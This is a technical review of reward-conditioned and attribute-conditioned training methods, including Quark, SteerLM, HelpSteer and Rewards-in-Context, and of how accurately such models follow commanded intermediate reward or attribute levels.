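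In *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a larger language model gave each document one of five labels from "low" to "high". A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with these labels on its math and code data averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. In related runs the advantage almost disappeared when the prompt contained no label, so the models were clearly using the labels. All five labels were available at test time, but the paper measured accuracy on tasks such as math and coding, which can show which label gives the best answers but not whether "medium" produces text that the labeling model would call medium.

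Castillo and colleagues instead used many labels with little gradation. In their larger model, a user can turn each of 844 features on or off, or leave it unset. The training labels record only whether a feature is present anywhere in a stretch of text, however weakly, so they discard its strength much as a threshold does.

Labels of any kind can also harm the base distribution, the model's behavior without a command. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address before its text. A model trained only on such data scored 28.8 on a set of science questions when the address was missing, against 42.7 for an ordinary model. Training on plain text for the last 10% of the run fixed this, and the model still responded to addresses. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address lowered toxicity several-fold. *When Does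 Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) traced the harm to short prompts in experiments with artificial grammars. A model that has always had labels gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words.

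## How does Quark use reward tokens?

Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) adds reward tokens to a pretrained model and trains the model on its own responses. Lu and colleagues designed it to remove unwanted behavior such as toxicity, and it matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning method at this. It has tokens for intermediate levels as well as for "good" and "bad", and the text generated with them ranks in the right order, from worst to best. But each token represents a position in a ranking, and the scores at that position changed during training.

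### Sample, sort, train, repeat

Quark needs a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a program that scores text. The model first answers each prompt, and the scored responses form a pool. Three steps then repeat:

1. Sort the pool by reward and divide it into K groups of equal size, called *quantiles*. Give each group its own reward token, from r₁ for the lowest scores to r_K for the highest.
2. Train the model to predict each response from its prompt and reward token, drawing equally from all K groups.
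3. Have the model answer the prompts again with the top token in the input, score the new responses and add them to the pool.

Suppose Quark has a pool of six responses and three reward tokens, and the reward is one minus a toxicity score, so 1 is harmless and 0 is very toxic. After the first round of training, the model answers the same six prompts again, conditioned on the highest-reward token, and the new responses score 0.65, 0.80, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97.

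| | Lowest token | Middle token | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Round 2 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 |

The model wrote the 0.65 response under the top token, but in round 2 that response becomes an example for the lowest token. Relabeling failures under the top token this way supplies some of the feedback that a single pass of reward-conditioned training lacks. The middle tokens get no such correction because the model never writes under them during training. The old 0.60 response also drops to the lowest token and the old 0.90 response to the middle one, although their text hasn't changed.

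Step 2 maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the groups and the examples in them:

log p(y | x, r_k) − β × Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, y_<t, r_k) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and y_<t is the tokens before position t. The first term is the usual reward-conditioned loss with its sign reversed. The second term limits how far p moves from p₀, as in RLHF, but puts p₀ first in the KL divergence. This order penalizes p most for giving very low probability to tokens that are likely under p₀. Quark computes the divergence exactly at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, whereas PPO, the usual RLHF optimizer, estimates it from the tokens the model sampled.

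The ideal solution is a mixture. At each position it gives a token the probability

(q_k + β × p₀) / (1 + β)

where q_k is how often the token comes next at that point among the responses in group k. With β = 0.05, the value in the toxicity experiment, the mixture is about 95% the group's own text and 5% the original model. The penalty therefore pulls the output under every reward token slightly toward the original model's behavior.

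### Results on toxicity, sentiment and repetition

For the toxicity test, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with rewards from Perspective API on 85,000 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke offensive text. They used five reward tokens and collected new responses 16 times over 8,000 training steps. They then gave the model 10,000 other prompts, always with the token for the highest reward, and generated 25 continuations of each. "Average maximum toxicity" is the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts.

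| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. DExperts, the best earlier method in the comparison, steers generation with two helper models and loses much of GPT-2's fluency, while Quark keeps most of it. On story-writing prompts unlike those in training, the average maximum toxicity was 0.572 for GPT-2, 0.234 for PPO and 0.193 for Quark.

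Quark's lead over PPO is less certain than the table suggests. Perspective API supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, and the figures come from single runs without error bars. People comparing pairs of texts judged Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied at 12% each, though Quark led by 15% to 8% on the story prompts.

In the sentiment test, the models had to continue each prompt in the opposite mood. Quark's model wrote positive continuations of negative prompts 47% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO's. It wrote negative continuations of positive prompts 73% of the time, compared with 68% for PPO's.

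The repetition test used a smaller GPT-2 model and eight reward tokens, with the variety of word sequences as the reward. Lu and colleagues generated half of the new responses by always taking the most probable token, which often causes repetition, so that the pool would contain text at many reward levels. Quark raised the variety score from 0.04 to 0.35, compared with 0.61 for unlikelihood training against repeated words. Combining the two methods gave 0.67.

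### What does each part contribute?

Lu and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with parts of the method changed and measured the results on a separate set of prompts.

| Version | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Train only on the top group | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Collect new text under random tokens | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Collect new text from the original model | 0.291 | 12.53 |
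| Use no tokens and train only on the top group | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Training on the top group alone gave by far the lowest toxicity, but it made the writing less varied. The dist-2 score, which counts distinct two-word sequences relative to the length of the text, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of responses. As in pretraining, also training on the worse text, labeled with its own reward tokens, seems to keep the model's language varied.

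Using more reward tokens also lowered toxicity but slightly worsened language quality. The top token marks the best 20% of the pool with five groups and the best 10% with ten, so a command for the top level becomes more selective. The exact KL penalty had almost no effect on toxicity, which was 0.192 without any penalty. It improved perplexity from 13.29 to 12.72, while the estimated version made perplexity worse.

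Quark's success under the top token depends on sampling mostly with that token. Sampling with random tokens would give the intermediate reward levels fresh examples, but it raised toxicity under the top token by almost half.

### What does a middle token stand for?

Besides testing the top reward token, Lu and colleagues measured the chance of toxic output under each of the five tokens during training. At every round, the chance was lower with each better token. This is good evidence that all five tokens affected the output and that the model had learned their ranking.

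The same measurements show why ranking is not enough for accuracy. Toxicity fell during training under every token, including the one for the worst group, so someone who measured the third token early in training and used it later would have received less toxic text than expected. The result also can't be checked against a commanded toxicity score, because each token specifies only a rank, such as "third of five".

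Suppose the first pool holds 100 responses with toxicity spread evenly from 0 to 1. The third of five tokens covers scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and an ideal model given that token writes text with an average toxicity of 0.5 (ignoring the small effect of the KL penalty). Training then adds 80 responses written under the top token, with toxicity spread evenly from 0 to 0.4. Each token now covers 36 of the 180 responses, so the score boundaries between tokens move.

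| Token | Toxicity in round one | Average | Toxicity later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (best) | 0–0.2 | 0.10 | 0–0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.70 | 0.36–0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1 (worst) | 0.8–1 | 0.90 | 0.64–1 | 0.82 |

The order is perfect both times, but the third token has gone from 0.5 to 0.3. More rounds would move it further. After four additions as large as the first pool, the original model's responses would make up a fifth of the total. If all the later text were cleaner than all of the original text, the worst token would cover everything the original model wrote, and the other four would divide up the later text.

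Fixed score bands would prevent this drift. If the third token always marked toxicity from 0.4 to 0.6, later additions to the pool could not change its meaning. But the bands would fill unevenly, holding 60, 60, 20, 20 and 20 responses in the example, from cleanest to most toxic. The three most toxic bands would gain few responses while new text came only from the top token, so the model would keep learning those levels from its earliest responses. Fixed bands also need a scorer that doesn't change. Lu and colleagues note that their scores reflect the version of Perspective API online between January and May 2022.

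A developer could keep Quark's quantiles and calibrate them after training, when the scores each token represents no longer change. Measuring the average score under each token would give a table for converting tokens to scores, but the table would have only K levels, and any further training would make it out of date. It could also be wrong for a particular prompt, because Quark sorts responses to all prompts together. A provocative prompt may have very few responses in the top group, and a harmless one may have very few in the bottom group.

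Lu and colleagues propose a cruder way to use the separate tokens, by deleting the ones for the most toxic groups before releasing a model so that users cannot command those levels directly. The researchers expect this to make toxic output less likely but do not present it as a guarantee.

### Do later methods command anything but the top?

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, a 2023 paper on language models that explain their own answers, extends Quark to several rewards. The extended method sorts the pool separately for each reward and gives each reward its own tokens, so each token still represents a rank within the pool.

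*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tokens with written criticism. A seven-billion-parameter model answered math problems, a second language model commented on the answers, and the first model learned to predict each answer from the problem and the comment. The first model was then asked for answers to new problems that would earn positive comments, and it trained on the comments it actually received. Repeating this step raised its average accuracy on five math tests from 28.8% to 38.7%, about the same as a strong reinforcement learning method.

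Luo and colleagues also tried other commands, which few studies of this kind do. On one math test, their model's accuracy was 68.5% under a positive comment, 61.1% under a neutral one and 17.1% under a negative one. A standard instruction-trained version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% whatever comment it was told to earn. Their model had clearly learned to use the command, but the neutral result is little evidence of accuracy at a middle level, because the neutral comment described a correct but wordy solution, and a response that matched it would have been correct. The 68.5% is close to the model's score before the repeated rounds (68.7%) and well below its score after them (76.5%), so the test probably used the earlier model. If so, it can't show whether the other commands kept their meaning after those rounds.

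When the requested comments praised conciseness, responses grew shorter over repeated rounds and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest that short answers earned the praise and that training on them made the next answers even shorter. Removing comments about length stopped the decline. So a label in words can drift too if it describes a direction ("concise") without naming an amount.

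RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, made the loop prominent in robotics. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied it in *π∗0.6* to a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Robots attempt a task while people record whether they succeed and sometimes step in to correct them. A second model estimates the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better it is than the usual behavior at that point. The training input then includes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the robot runs with the positive label in its input. On the harder tasks, including making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled and failures fell by roughly half.

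RECAP has no intermediate level, and its positive label is relative in two ways. The label depends on advantage, which compares an action with typical behavior, and typical behavior improves from round to round. It also depends on a cutoff, which Amin and colleagues generally set so that about 40% of each round's attempts counted as positive, or about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where they wanted more speed. The same movement can therefore count as positive in one round and negative in the next. They restart each round from the pretrained model to avoid drift, which limits accumulated changes to the model, but the label's meaning can still change between rounds.

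Other robot studies from 2026 use similar labels. *ROVE* (2026) and the version of RECAP tested in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, label an action positive if its advantage is above the 70th percentile. *ALIGN* (2026) notes that another robot model, χ₀, also reduces its estimates to a binary label.

Physical Intelligence's next model has labels much closer to fixed score bands. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each recorded attempt with its length, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, and a quality score from 1 to 5, and they mark segments that contain mistakes. An attempt labeled "2000 steps" took between 1,750 and 2,250 steps, and that range stays the same even if later robots are faster. With these labels, a user could request a middling speed or quality, but Ai and colleagues describe commanding high speed, high quality and no mistakes.

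Zhou and Levine (2026) directly tested many levels in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*. They trained on fixed data from simulated robot tasks, without repeatedly collecting new data as Quark does, and compared requested with achieved advantage on 20 tasks. An ordinary advantage-conditioned model barely responded to the request. Raising it from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the model's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise used to generate them. Task performance was essentially the same at every requested level, and switching to a transformer didn't help.

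This happened partly because the data usually contained only one action for each situation, so the model had few examples of how behavior should change with the request. Zhou and Levine generated extra actions for the same situations, scored them and added them to the training data. They also trained the conditioned part of the model as a correction to an unconditioned part. With both changes, achieved advantage closely followed requested advantage. Quark's repeated sampling may help in a similar way, because the same prompt can appear in the pool with several responses and different reward tokens.

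Zhou and Levine see matching a requested level as a limitation because it discourages actions better than requested. Their final method therefore compares the model's outputs under a high and a low request and uses the difference to push actions toward higher advantage.

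## How does SteerLM set attribute levels?

SteerLM gives a model several separate controls, such as quality, humor and toxicity, each set with a number from 0 to 9. These numbers come from a fixed scale, unlike Quark's tokens, which mark a rank in a changing pool of text. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these labels greatly improve a model's answers when the user asks for the best quality. They measured intermediate levels only for toxicity. Higher settings gave more toxic text, but going from the lowest setting to the highest changed the measured score very little. SteerLM 2.0 trains the model to match the commanded levels, but its developers trained it on a single combination of levels.

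### Four training steps

Dong and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, started with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers rated each response. They kept seven of the rated attributes and converted every rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. A response's label is a line of text that begins, for example, "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9" and continues with the other four attributes. Training then has four steps:

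1. Train an *attribute prediction model*, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes the label. It does the job of a reward model but gives seven scores instead of one.
2. Use this model to label the training data. Its labels replace the volunteers' ratings in Open Assistant, and it also labels about 349,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset without attribute ratings.
3. Finetune a base model to predict each response from its prompt and label. This is ordinary reward-conditioned training with a list of scores in the input.
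4. Have the finetuned model answer the training prompts under labels that all include "quality:9". Score the new responses with the attribute prediction model, then finetune again on the responses and the labels they earned.

The fourth step works like a single round of Quark, which also relabels responses that miss the top level. Comparing the commanded quality of these responses with their predicted quality would measure the model's accuracy on its own scale, but Dong and colleagues report only how much the step improved quality.

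Relabeling in the second step should make the labels more consistent, because volunteers differ in how strictly they rate, while the prediction model applies one standard. But the model writes only the most probable number, which hides its uncertainty. Suppose it gives a mildly rude reply a 40% chance of toxicity 0, a 30% chance of 3 and a 30% chance of 6. The reply gets the label 0. If many borderline replies are labeled this way, some rude text will be labeled "toxicity:0" and the middle levels will have few examples. A regression model, which outputs a number directly, would predict about 2.7, the average weighted by those probabilities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, switched to a regression model and found that it worked better.

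### How much do the labels improve answers?

Dong and colleagues added the parts of SteerLM one at a time to a 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 scored each version's answers to 80 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, and the table gives each version's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's.

| Version | Score relative to ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Finetuning on Open Assistant without labels | 79.7% |
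| + volunteers' ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| + further training on 3,400 top-quality responses | 98.1% |
| + predicted labels in place of volunteers' ratings | 102.7% |
| + more conversations from other datasets | 103.7% |
| + sampling at top quality and retraining | 104.2% |

The first two versions train on the same conversations, so the gain of 16.5 points, about two thirds of the total improvement, comes from labeling them and then asking for high quality. The final sampling step added only half a point, and *HelpSteer* later dropped it because the gain was so small. Labels also helped in *HelpSteer*'s results on a different model, Llama 2 70B, which scored 7.54 out of 10 with them on MT Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 6.29 after finetuning without them.

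GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to long answers, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. This may have inflated the scores GPT-4 gave SteerLM. Human raters also ranked SteerLM first among three models, with an estimated 59% chance of beating ChatGPT-3.5 on a given prompt, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

Every SteerLM answer in these comparisons had quality and helpfulness set to 9 and the other attributes set to 0, so the results don't show what a command for quality 5 would produce.

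### Toxicity at four settings

Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity setting on the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful responses from a model. They chose conversations from the most inappropriate of the dataset's five ranks. The model answered with toxicity set to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and Perspective API, the scorer that Quark's developers also used, rated the answers from 0 to 1.

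| Commanded toxicity | Average Perspective score | Change from the previous setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | |
| 3 | 0.086 | +0.023 |
| 6 | 0.096 | +0.010 |
| 9 | 0.104 | +0.008 |

The average score rises with the setting, but only by 0.041 from the lowest setting to the highest, and 56% of that increase comes from the first step. ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 0.066 on the same prompts, slightly above SteerLM at its lowest setting. Raising the setting from 6 to 9 would change SteerLM's average by less than 0.01.

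These figures can't be used to calculate how far the outputs missed their commanded levels, because the commands follow Open Assistant's ratings on a scale of 0 to 9, while a Perspective score estimates the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. A command of 6 therefore need not produce a Perspective score of 0.67 (6/9). The test shows only the order and spread of the outputs. Scoring the same answers with SteerLM's own attribute prediction model would have put commands and results on the same scale.

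The spread might also be small partly because Perspective measures rude or hostile language, so a polite answer that helps with something harmful can score low. Toxic responses may also have been too rare in the training data for the model to learn distinct levels.

A few very toxic answers could account for the highest average, since 95 answers at 0.06 and five at 0.94 would average 0.104. The last two steps are small enough to be partly noise. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.1, each average would have a standard error of 0.01. Using the same prompts at every setting makes the comparison more reliable, but the paper gives no error bars.

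Dong and colleagues suggest using the adjustable toxicity level for video game characters and for testing other systems' defenses. They also recognize that malicious users could raise it, and propose letting most users control only some of the attributes.

### Two examples of humor

The evidence for the humor setting is only anecdotal and comes from two prompts. When asked to tell a joke, the model told one with humor set to 9 but replied "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or lower. A weak joke seems a better match for a setting of 6 than a refusal, so for this prompt the setting worked more like an on/off switch than a gradual control.

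The other prompt asked for a good way to spend a day. At humor levels from 0 to 3, the model listed activities. At 6 it added a playful reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" On this prompt, the middle setting did produce a response between the two extremes.

Funny responses were uncommon in Open Assistant, where the average humor rating was 0.72 on a scale of 0 to 4, according to the *HelpSteer* paper. The model therefore had relatively few examples of how a moderately funny answer differs from a very funny one, especially for any particular kind of request.

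### What do HelpSteer's levels mean?

The *HelpSteer* dataset has clearer scales, because annotators received a written description of every level from 0 to 4. It contains ratings of 37,120 responses on five attributes. The averages in the table come from its successor, *HelpSteer2*, which uses the same attributes.

| Attribute | Meaning of level 2 | Meaning of level 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
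| Helpfulness | Partly useful but misses the overall goal | Does exactly what the user wanted | 2.87 |
| Correctness | Mixes correct and incorrect information | Accurate and complete | 2.96 |
| Coherence | A little unclear or inconsistent | Perfectly clear | 3.64 |
| Complexity | Readable with a high-school education | Written at an expert's level | 1.70 |
| Verbosity | About average length for the request | Very long or detailed | 2.00 |

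Commanding level 2 for helpfulness or correctness means requesting a flawed answer, but level 2 for complexity or verbosity may be exactly what the reader needs, and a higher level could be worse.

Ratings on a fixed scale with written definitions also give a commanded number a more similar meaning across prompts than scores from a standard reward model do. The zero point of a standard reward model is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* that it can even differ between prompts, so a score of 4 on one prompt may represent a worse answer than a score of 2 on another.

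In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues varied the complexity and verbosity settings of a model trained with these labels. Raising verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity to 4 increased the text's US school grade level from 8.5 to 9.1, as estimated by a formula based on sentence and word length. That is a small change for a scale that runs from language a child could understand to the professional language of a lawyer or scientist, though the formula would miss a shift to harder ideas expressed in short sentences. The model's usual settings also include complexity 4 but produced text at grade 8.7, perhaps because the other attributes or the prompts differed. The paper reports results only for the two ends of each range, so it is unclear how evenly the levels in between were spaced.

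### Can a user set the attributes separately?

A label with several attributes can specify a combination of levels that no response to the prompt could have. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness at 10 and verbosity at 1. If no very short summary can be that helpful, the model has seen no example of this combination, and they argue that its output may be uncontrolled. Bayes' rule also leaves the distribution of responses undefined in this case, because the label has probability zero.

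They argue this rather than test it, and the argument depends on how raters define the attributes. HelpSteer's annotators judged verbosity relative to what the prompt asks for. One of their training examples, a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, earned 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

Strongly correlated attributes are a more common problem. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so few examples score high on one and low on the other. Verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06, so they should be much easier to control separately.

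### SteerLM 2.0 trains toward the command

Wang and colleagues write in *HelpSteer2* that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly make responses follow the commanded attributes. It learns from correctly labeled examples, but its main training stage doesn't include a check on what the model writes under a given command. SteerLM 2.0 adds this check by having the model write several responses to a command and training it to make those that fit more probable.

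The target is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for a label, and the training objective is

minimize: KL( P(y | a, x) ‖ Q(y | a, x) )

averaged over prompts x and commands a. P is the ideal distribution over responses y, and Q is the model in training. Calculating P requires the probability that a response has each level, but the reward model outputs only a single score for each attribute. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the score as the center of a *Beta distribution*, a curve that spreads probability between 0 and 1. They divide the score by 4 to get r, then use 24r and 24(1 − r) as the curve's two parameters. The total of 24 sets the width of the curve, and they chose it to match their training data.

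For a response with a predicted score of 2, r is 0.5 and both parameters are 12. The curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 0.4 points on the original scale. If the five levels divide the range into equal parts, the response has a 67% chance of being level 2, about a 16% chance of being level 1, and the same chance of being level 3.

It would be hard to draw responses directly from P, so the original SteerLM model, Q′, writes them instead. Each response gets an *importance weight* to correct for the difference:

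w = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x)

The first factor measures how well the response fits the command. The second is the response's probability under an ordinary finetuned model without commands. Dividing by Q′ reduces the weight of responses that the original SteerLM model generates too often. The method rescales the weights for each prompt to sum to one.

Training then subtracts a baseline from each weight, which makes the estimate less noisy. At the start, the baseline is one divided by the number of responses. Training makes a response more probable if its weight is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

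In the following invented example, the commanded level is 2 on one attribute. The model has written three responses, all with the same ratio of P(y | x) to Q′(y | a, x).

| Predicted score | Probability of level 2 | Rescaled weight | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.86 | 0.33 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.26 |

Training lowers the probability of the response that scores 3 as much as it does for the response that scores 1, so SteerLM 2.0 can penalize a response for scoring above the commanded level.

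The method still depends on which responses the model writes. Because the weights always sum to one, some response gets a high weight even if none fits the command. If every response to a command of 1 scored 3 or more, training would mostly favor the lowest-scoring ones. Repeating the process could gradually move the model toward the command, but it might take many rounds to reach a level that the model almost never produces.

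### One combination of levels

Wang and colleagues used 20,000 prompts, ten responses per prompt and two rounds of training. They acknowledge that in theory the method needs commands with many combinations of attribute levels. Since they wanted good responses, they used only one combination, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. The second stage therefore didn't train the published model to follow other commands. The method allows more than one combination, and the data format in NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0* documentation has a field for a separate attribute label with each prompt.

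The team evaluated the models on standard tests of answer quality, shown here for versions of Llama 3 70B.

| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning without labels | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Original SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 1 | 8.24 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 2 | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 improved on the original only on MT Bench, the benchmark Wang and colleagues also used to choose which saved version of a model to evaluate. None of these tests measures whether the responses had complexity 2 and verbosity 2. A higher MT Bench score could mean that the model follows its command more closely, or only that it writes better answers.

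Choosing 2 is nevertheless a practical case where a middle command worked better than the maximum. The *HelpSteer* model had used 4 for both complexity and verbosity. With the newer labels, Wang and colleagues found that setting both to 2 gave better responses, though they don't report how much better. They attribute this to the responses in *HelpSteer2* being more complex and about three times as long as those in *HelpSteer*. Average length rose from 497 to 1,493 characters, while the average verbosity rating rose only from 1.5 to 2.0. The meaning of a rating on a written scale can therefore also shift between datasets, because annotators judge length relative to the request and the two datasets contain different kinds of requests.

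Wang and colleagues also gave SteerLM models random labels to make some of the responses in *HelpSteer2* more varied. Human annotators then rated those responses on the same five attributes. Comparing the random labels with the ratings would directly test intermediate commands, but the researchers used the labels only to add variety.

### Later tests of similar controls

Researchers still disagree about how well SteerLM works. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a study of language models' control over several traits at once, credits it with "excellent calibration". The original toxicity and humor tests don't support that description because they never compare commands and outputs on the same scale. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that, in dialogue, its version of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and had very high perplexity, a sign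 of unnatural text. But that version was trained on responses sampled from the starting model, while Dong and colleagues trained mainly on existing conversations, so the original recipe may not have the same problem.

In 2026, Castillo and colleagues compared their own method with a SteerLM-style model. They finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,000 conversations whose answers had a particular theme, using prompts that listed attributes and their levels from 0 to 10. A language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly new answers expressed a requested theme. The model given attribute lists averaged 1.13, well above the 0.45 for instructions without this finetuning but below the 1.61 for a model finetuned on written instructions.

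That comparison does not test the levels. Castillo and colleagues set each attribute's level by how closely the attribute's description matched the requested theme, and they never varied the level to see whether the answers changed in proportion. They also had to choose the attributes before an answer existed, whereas in training they could check which attributes the answer showed. This mismatch may explain part of the gap between lists and sentences.

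Numbers in a prompt have some effect even without SteerLM's training. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) tested commands such as "formality: 2/7" for 35 attributes, and a language model judged the results on the same seven-point scale. The paper's alternative method, which adjusts the model's token probabilities during generation, raised the judged level by 0.58 points for each commanded point, and numeric instructions raised it by roughly half as much. Both fall well short of the full point that perfect accuracy would require. Even with the stronger method, raising the commanded level from 1 to 7 would raise the judged level by about 3.5 points instead of 6.

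*Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the model while it writes, aiming for chosen scores on HelpSteer2's five attributes rather than the highest ones. A small additional network predicts the finished response's scores from the model's internal state at each token. If the prediction misses the target, the method adjusts that state to reduce the squared distance between them. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests on two small models, the method reached the requested combinations of scores significantly more often than the alternatives they tested, including writing the target scores in the prompt.

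## How do numeric rewards in the prompt control several goals?

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method (RiC) that writes scores from several reward models into the prompt as decimal numbers. Commanding a higher score tends to produce a higher score, so one model can serve users who want different balances of, for example, helpfulness and harmlessness. But RiC isn't designed to hit the commanded numbers. The user chooses how much each goal matters, and a formula turns those weights into commanded scores, many of which almost no response could reach.

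### Writing scores into the prompt

RiC extends a method from *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which put a single decimal score in the prompt and trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the usual reward-conditioned loss.

With several rewards, the scales have to be comparable. RiC subtracts each reward's average over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation, so every reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose an answer has a raw harmlessness score of 2.1, where the dataset's average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 1.2. The normalized score is (2.1 − 1.5)/1.2 = 0.5. If its normalized helpfulness is −1.2, the relabelled prompt looks roughly like this:

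> How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth? harmless score: 0.5, helpful score: −1.2

The model then learns to predict the original answer, such as "Try washing it." RiC rounds each score to one decimal place, a much finer scale than SteerLM's whole numbers. A command of 0 means a response that is average for the training data, however good or bad that average is.

Yang and colleagues first finetuned Llama 2 7B on relabelled data for 20,000 steps. Few of the original responses scored highly on several rewards at once, so a second stage produced more of them:

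1. Take 20,000 training prompts and command the maximum on every reward except one. Give the remaining reward a random level within its range.
2. Have the model answer the prompts, and score the answers with the reward models.
3. Discard any answer that falls below the threshold on every reward. The threshold for each reward is the score that 70% of responses fail to exceed.
4. Write the achieved scores into the prompts of the remaining answers and finetune again, adding half as many original examples that passed the same filter.

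The random level in step 1 can supply new examples at middle levels of one reward while the others are high. Quark has no equivalent because it samples only under its top token. But step 3 removes answers that are middling on every reward. If the rewards are normally distributed, each threshold is about 0.5, so the filter keeps an answer that scores 0.3 and 0.9 but drops one that scores 0.3 and 0.3. The second stage therefore has no examples with average levels of both rewards.

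### How far does the score move?

Before combining rewards, Yang and colleagues trained models on one reward at a time and plotted achieved scores against commanded ones. The two were positively correlated for both harmlessness and helpfulness, though a positive correlation alone doesn't show accuracy. On the plots, commanded scores run from about −4 to 2 for harmlessness and −4 to 3 for helpfulness, while achieved scores run from about −3 to 2 for both. The narrower achieved range suggests that achieved scores rise by somewhat less than one point for each commanded point, but the paper gives no slope, correlation coefficient or measure of spread.

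Yang and colleagues also think the model may be able to extrapolate to higher rewards than it was trained on. The plots are weak evidence for this, because the highest training scores are about as high as the highest rewards commanded in the plots.

The main experiments used more extreme commands. To set the ends of each reward's range, the researchers drew 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and took the largest and smallest, which are usually around 4 and −4. In a normal distribution, only about one response in 30,000 scores above 4. The plots cover average achieved scores from about 0 to 1.2 for harmlessness and from about −1.5 to 1.5 for helpfulness. If these averages are on the same scale as the commands, as seems likely, changing a command by eight points moved average helpfulness by at most about three points and average harmlessness by little more than one.

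### From preference weights to commands

A RiC user enters weights that sum to one, such as 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, and the method converts them into commanded rewards. Yang and colleagues found that a conversion based on a small optimization problem gives better results than simply placing each command at the matching fraction of its range, where 0.7 becomes a point 70% of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

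The problem uses an assumed response curve, φ, for each reward. It takes the commanded reward R and gives the achieved reward z, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The conversion then looks for the achieved rewards that are best for this user:

maximize: w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where z₁ = φ₁(R₁) and z₂ = φ₂(R₂)

Without a further limit, the answer would always be the maximum of both. A constraint set therefore represents the trade-off between the goals:

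z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ ≤ 1

A second constraint says that the reward with the larger weight must get at least as high a z. The number p sets the shape of the trade-off. With p = 2, the possible results fill a quarter circle, and the best point on its edge lies in the direction of the weights. For any finite p above 1, the solution is

zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

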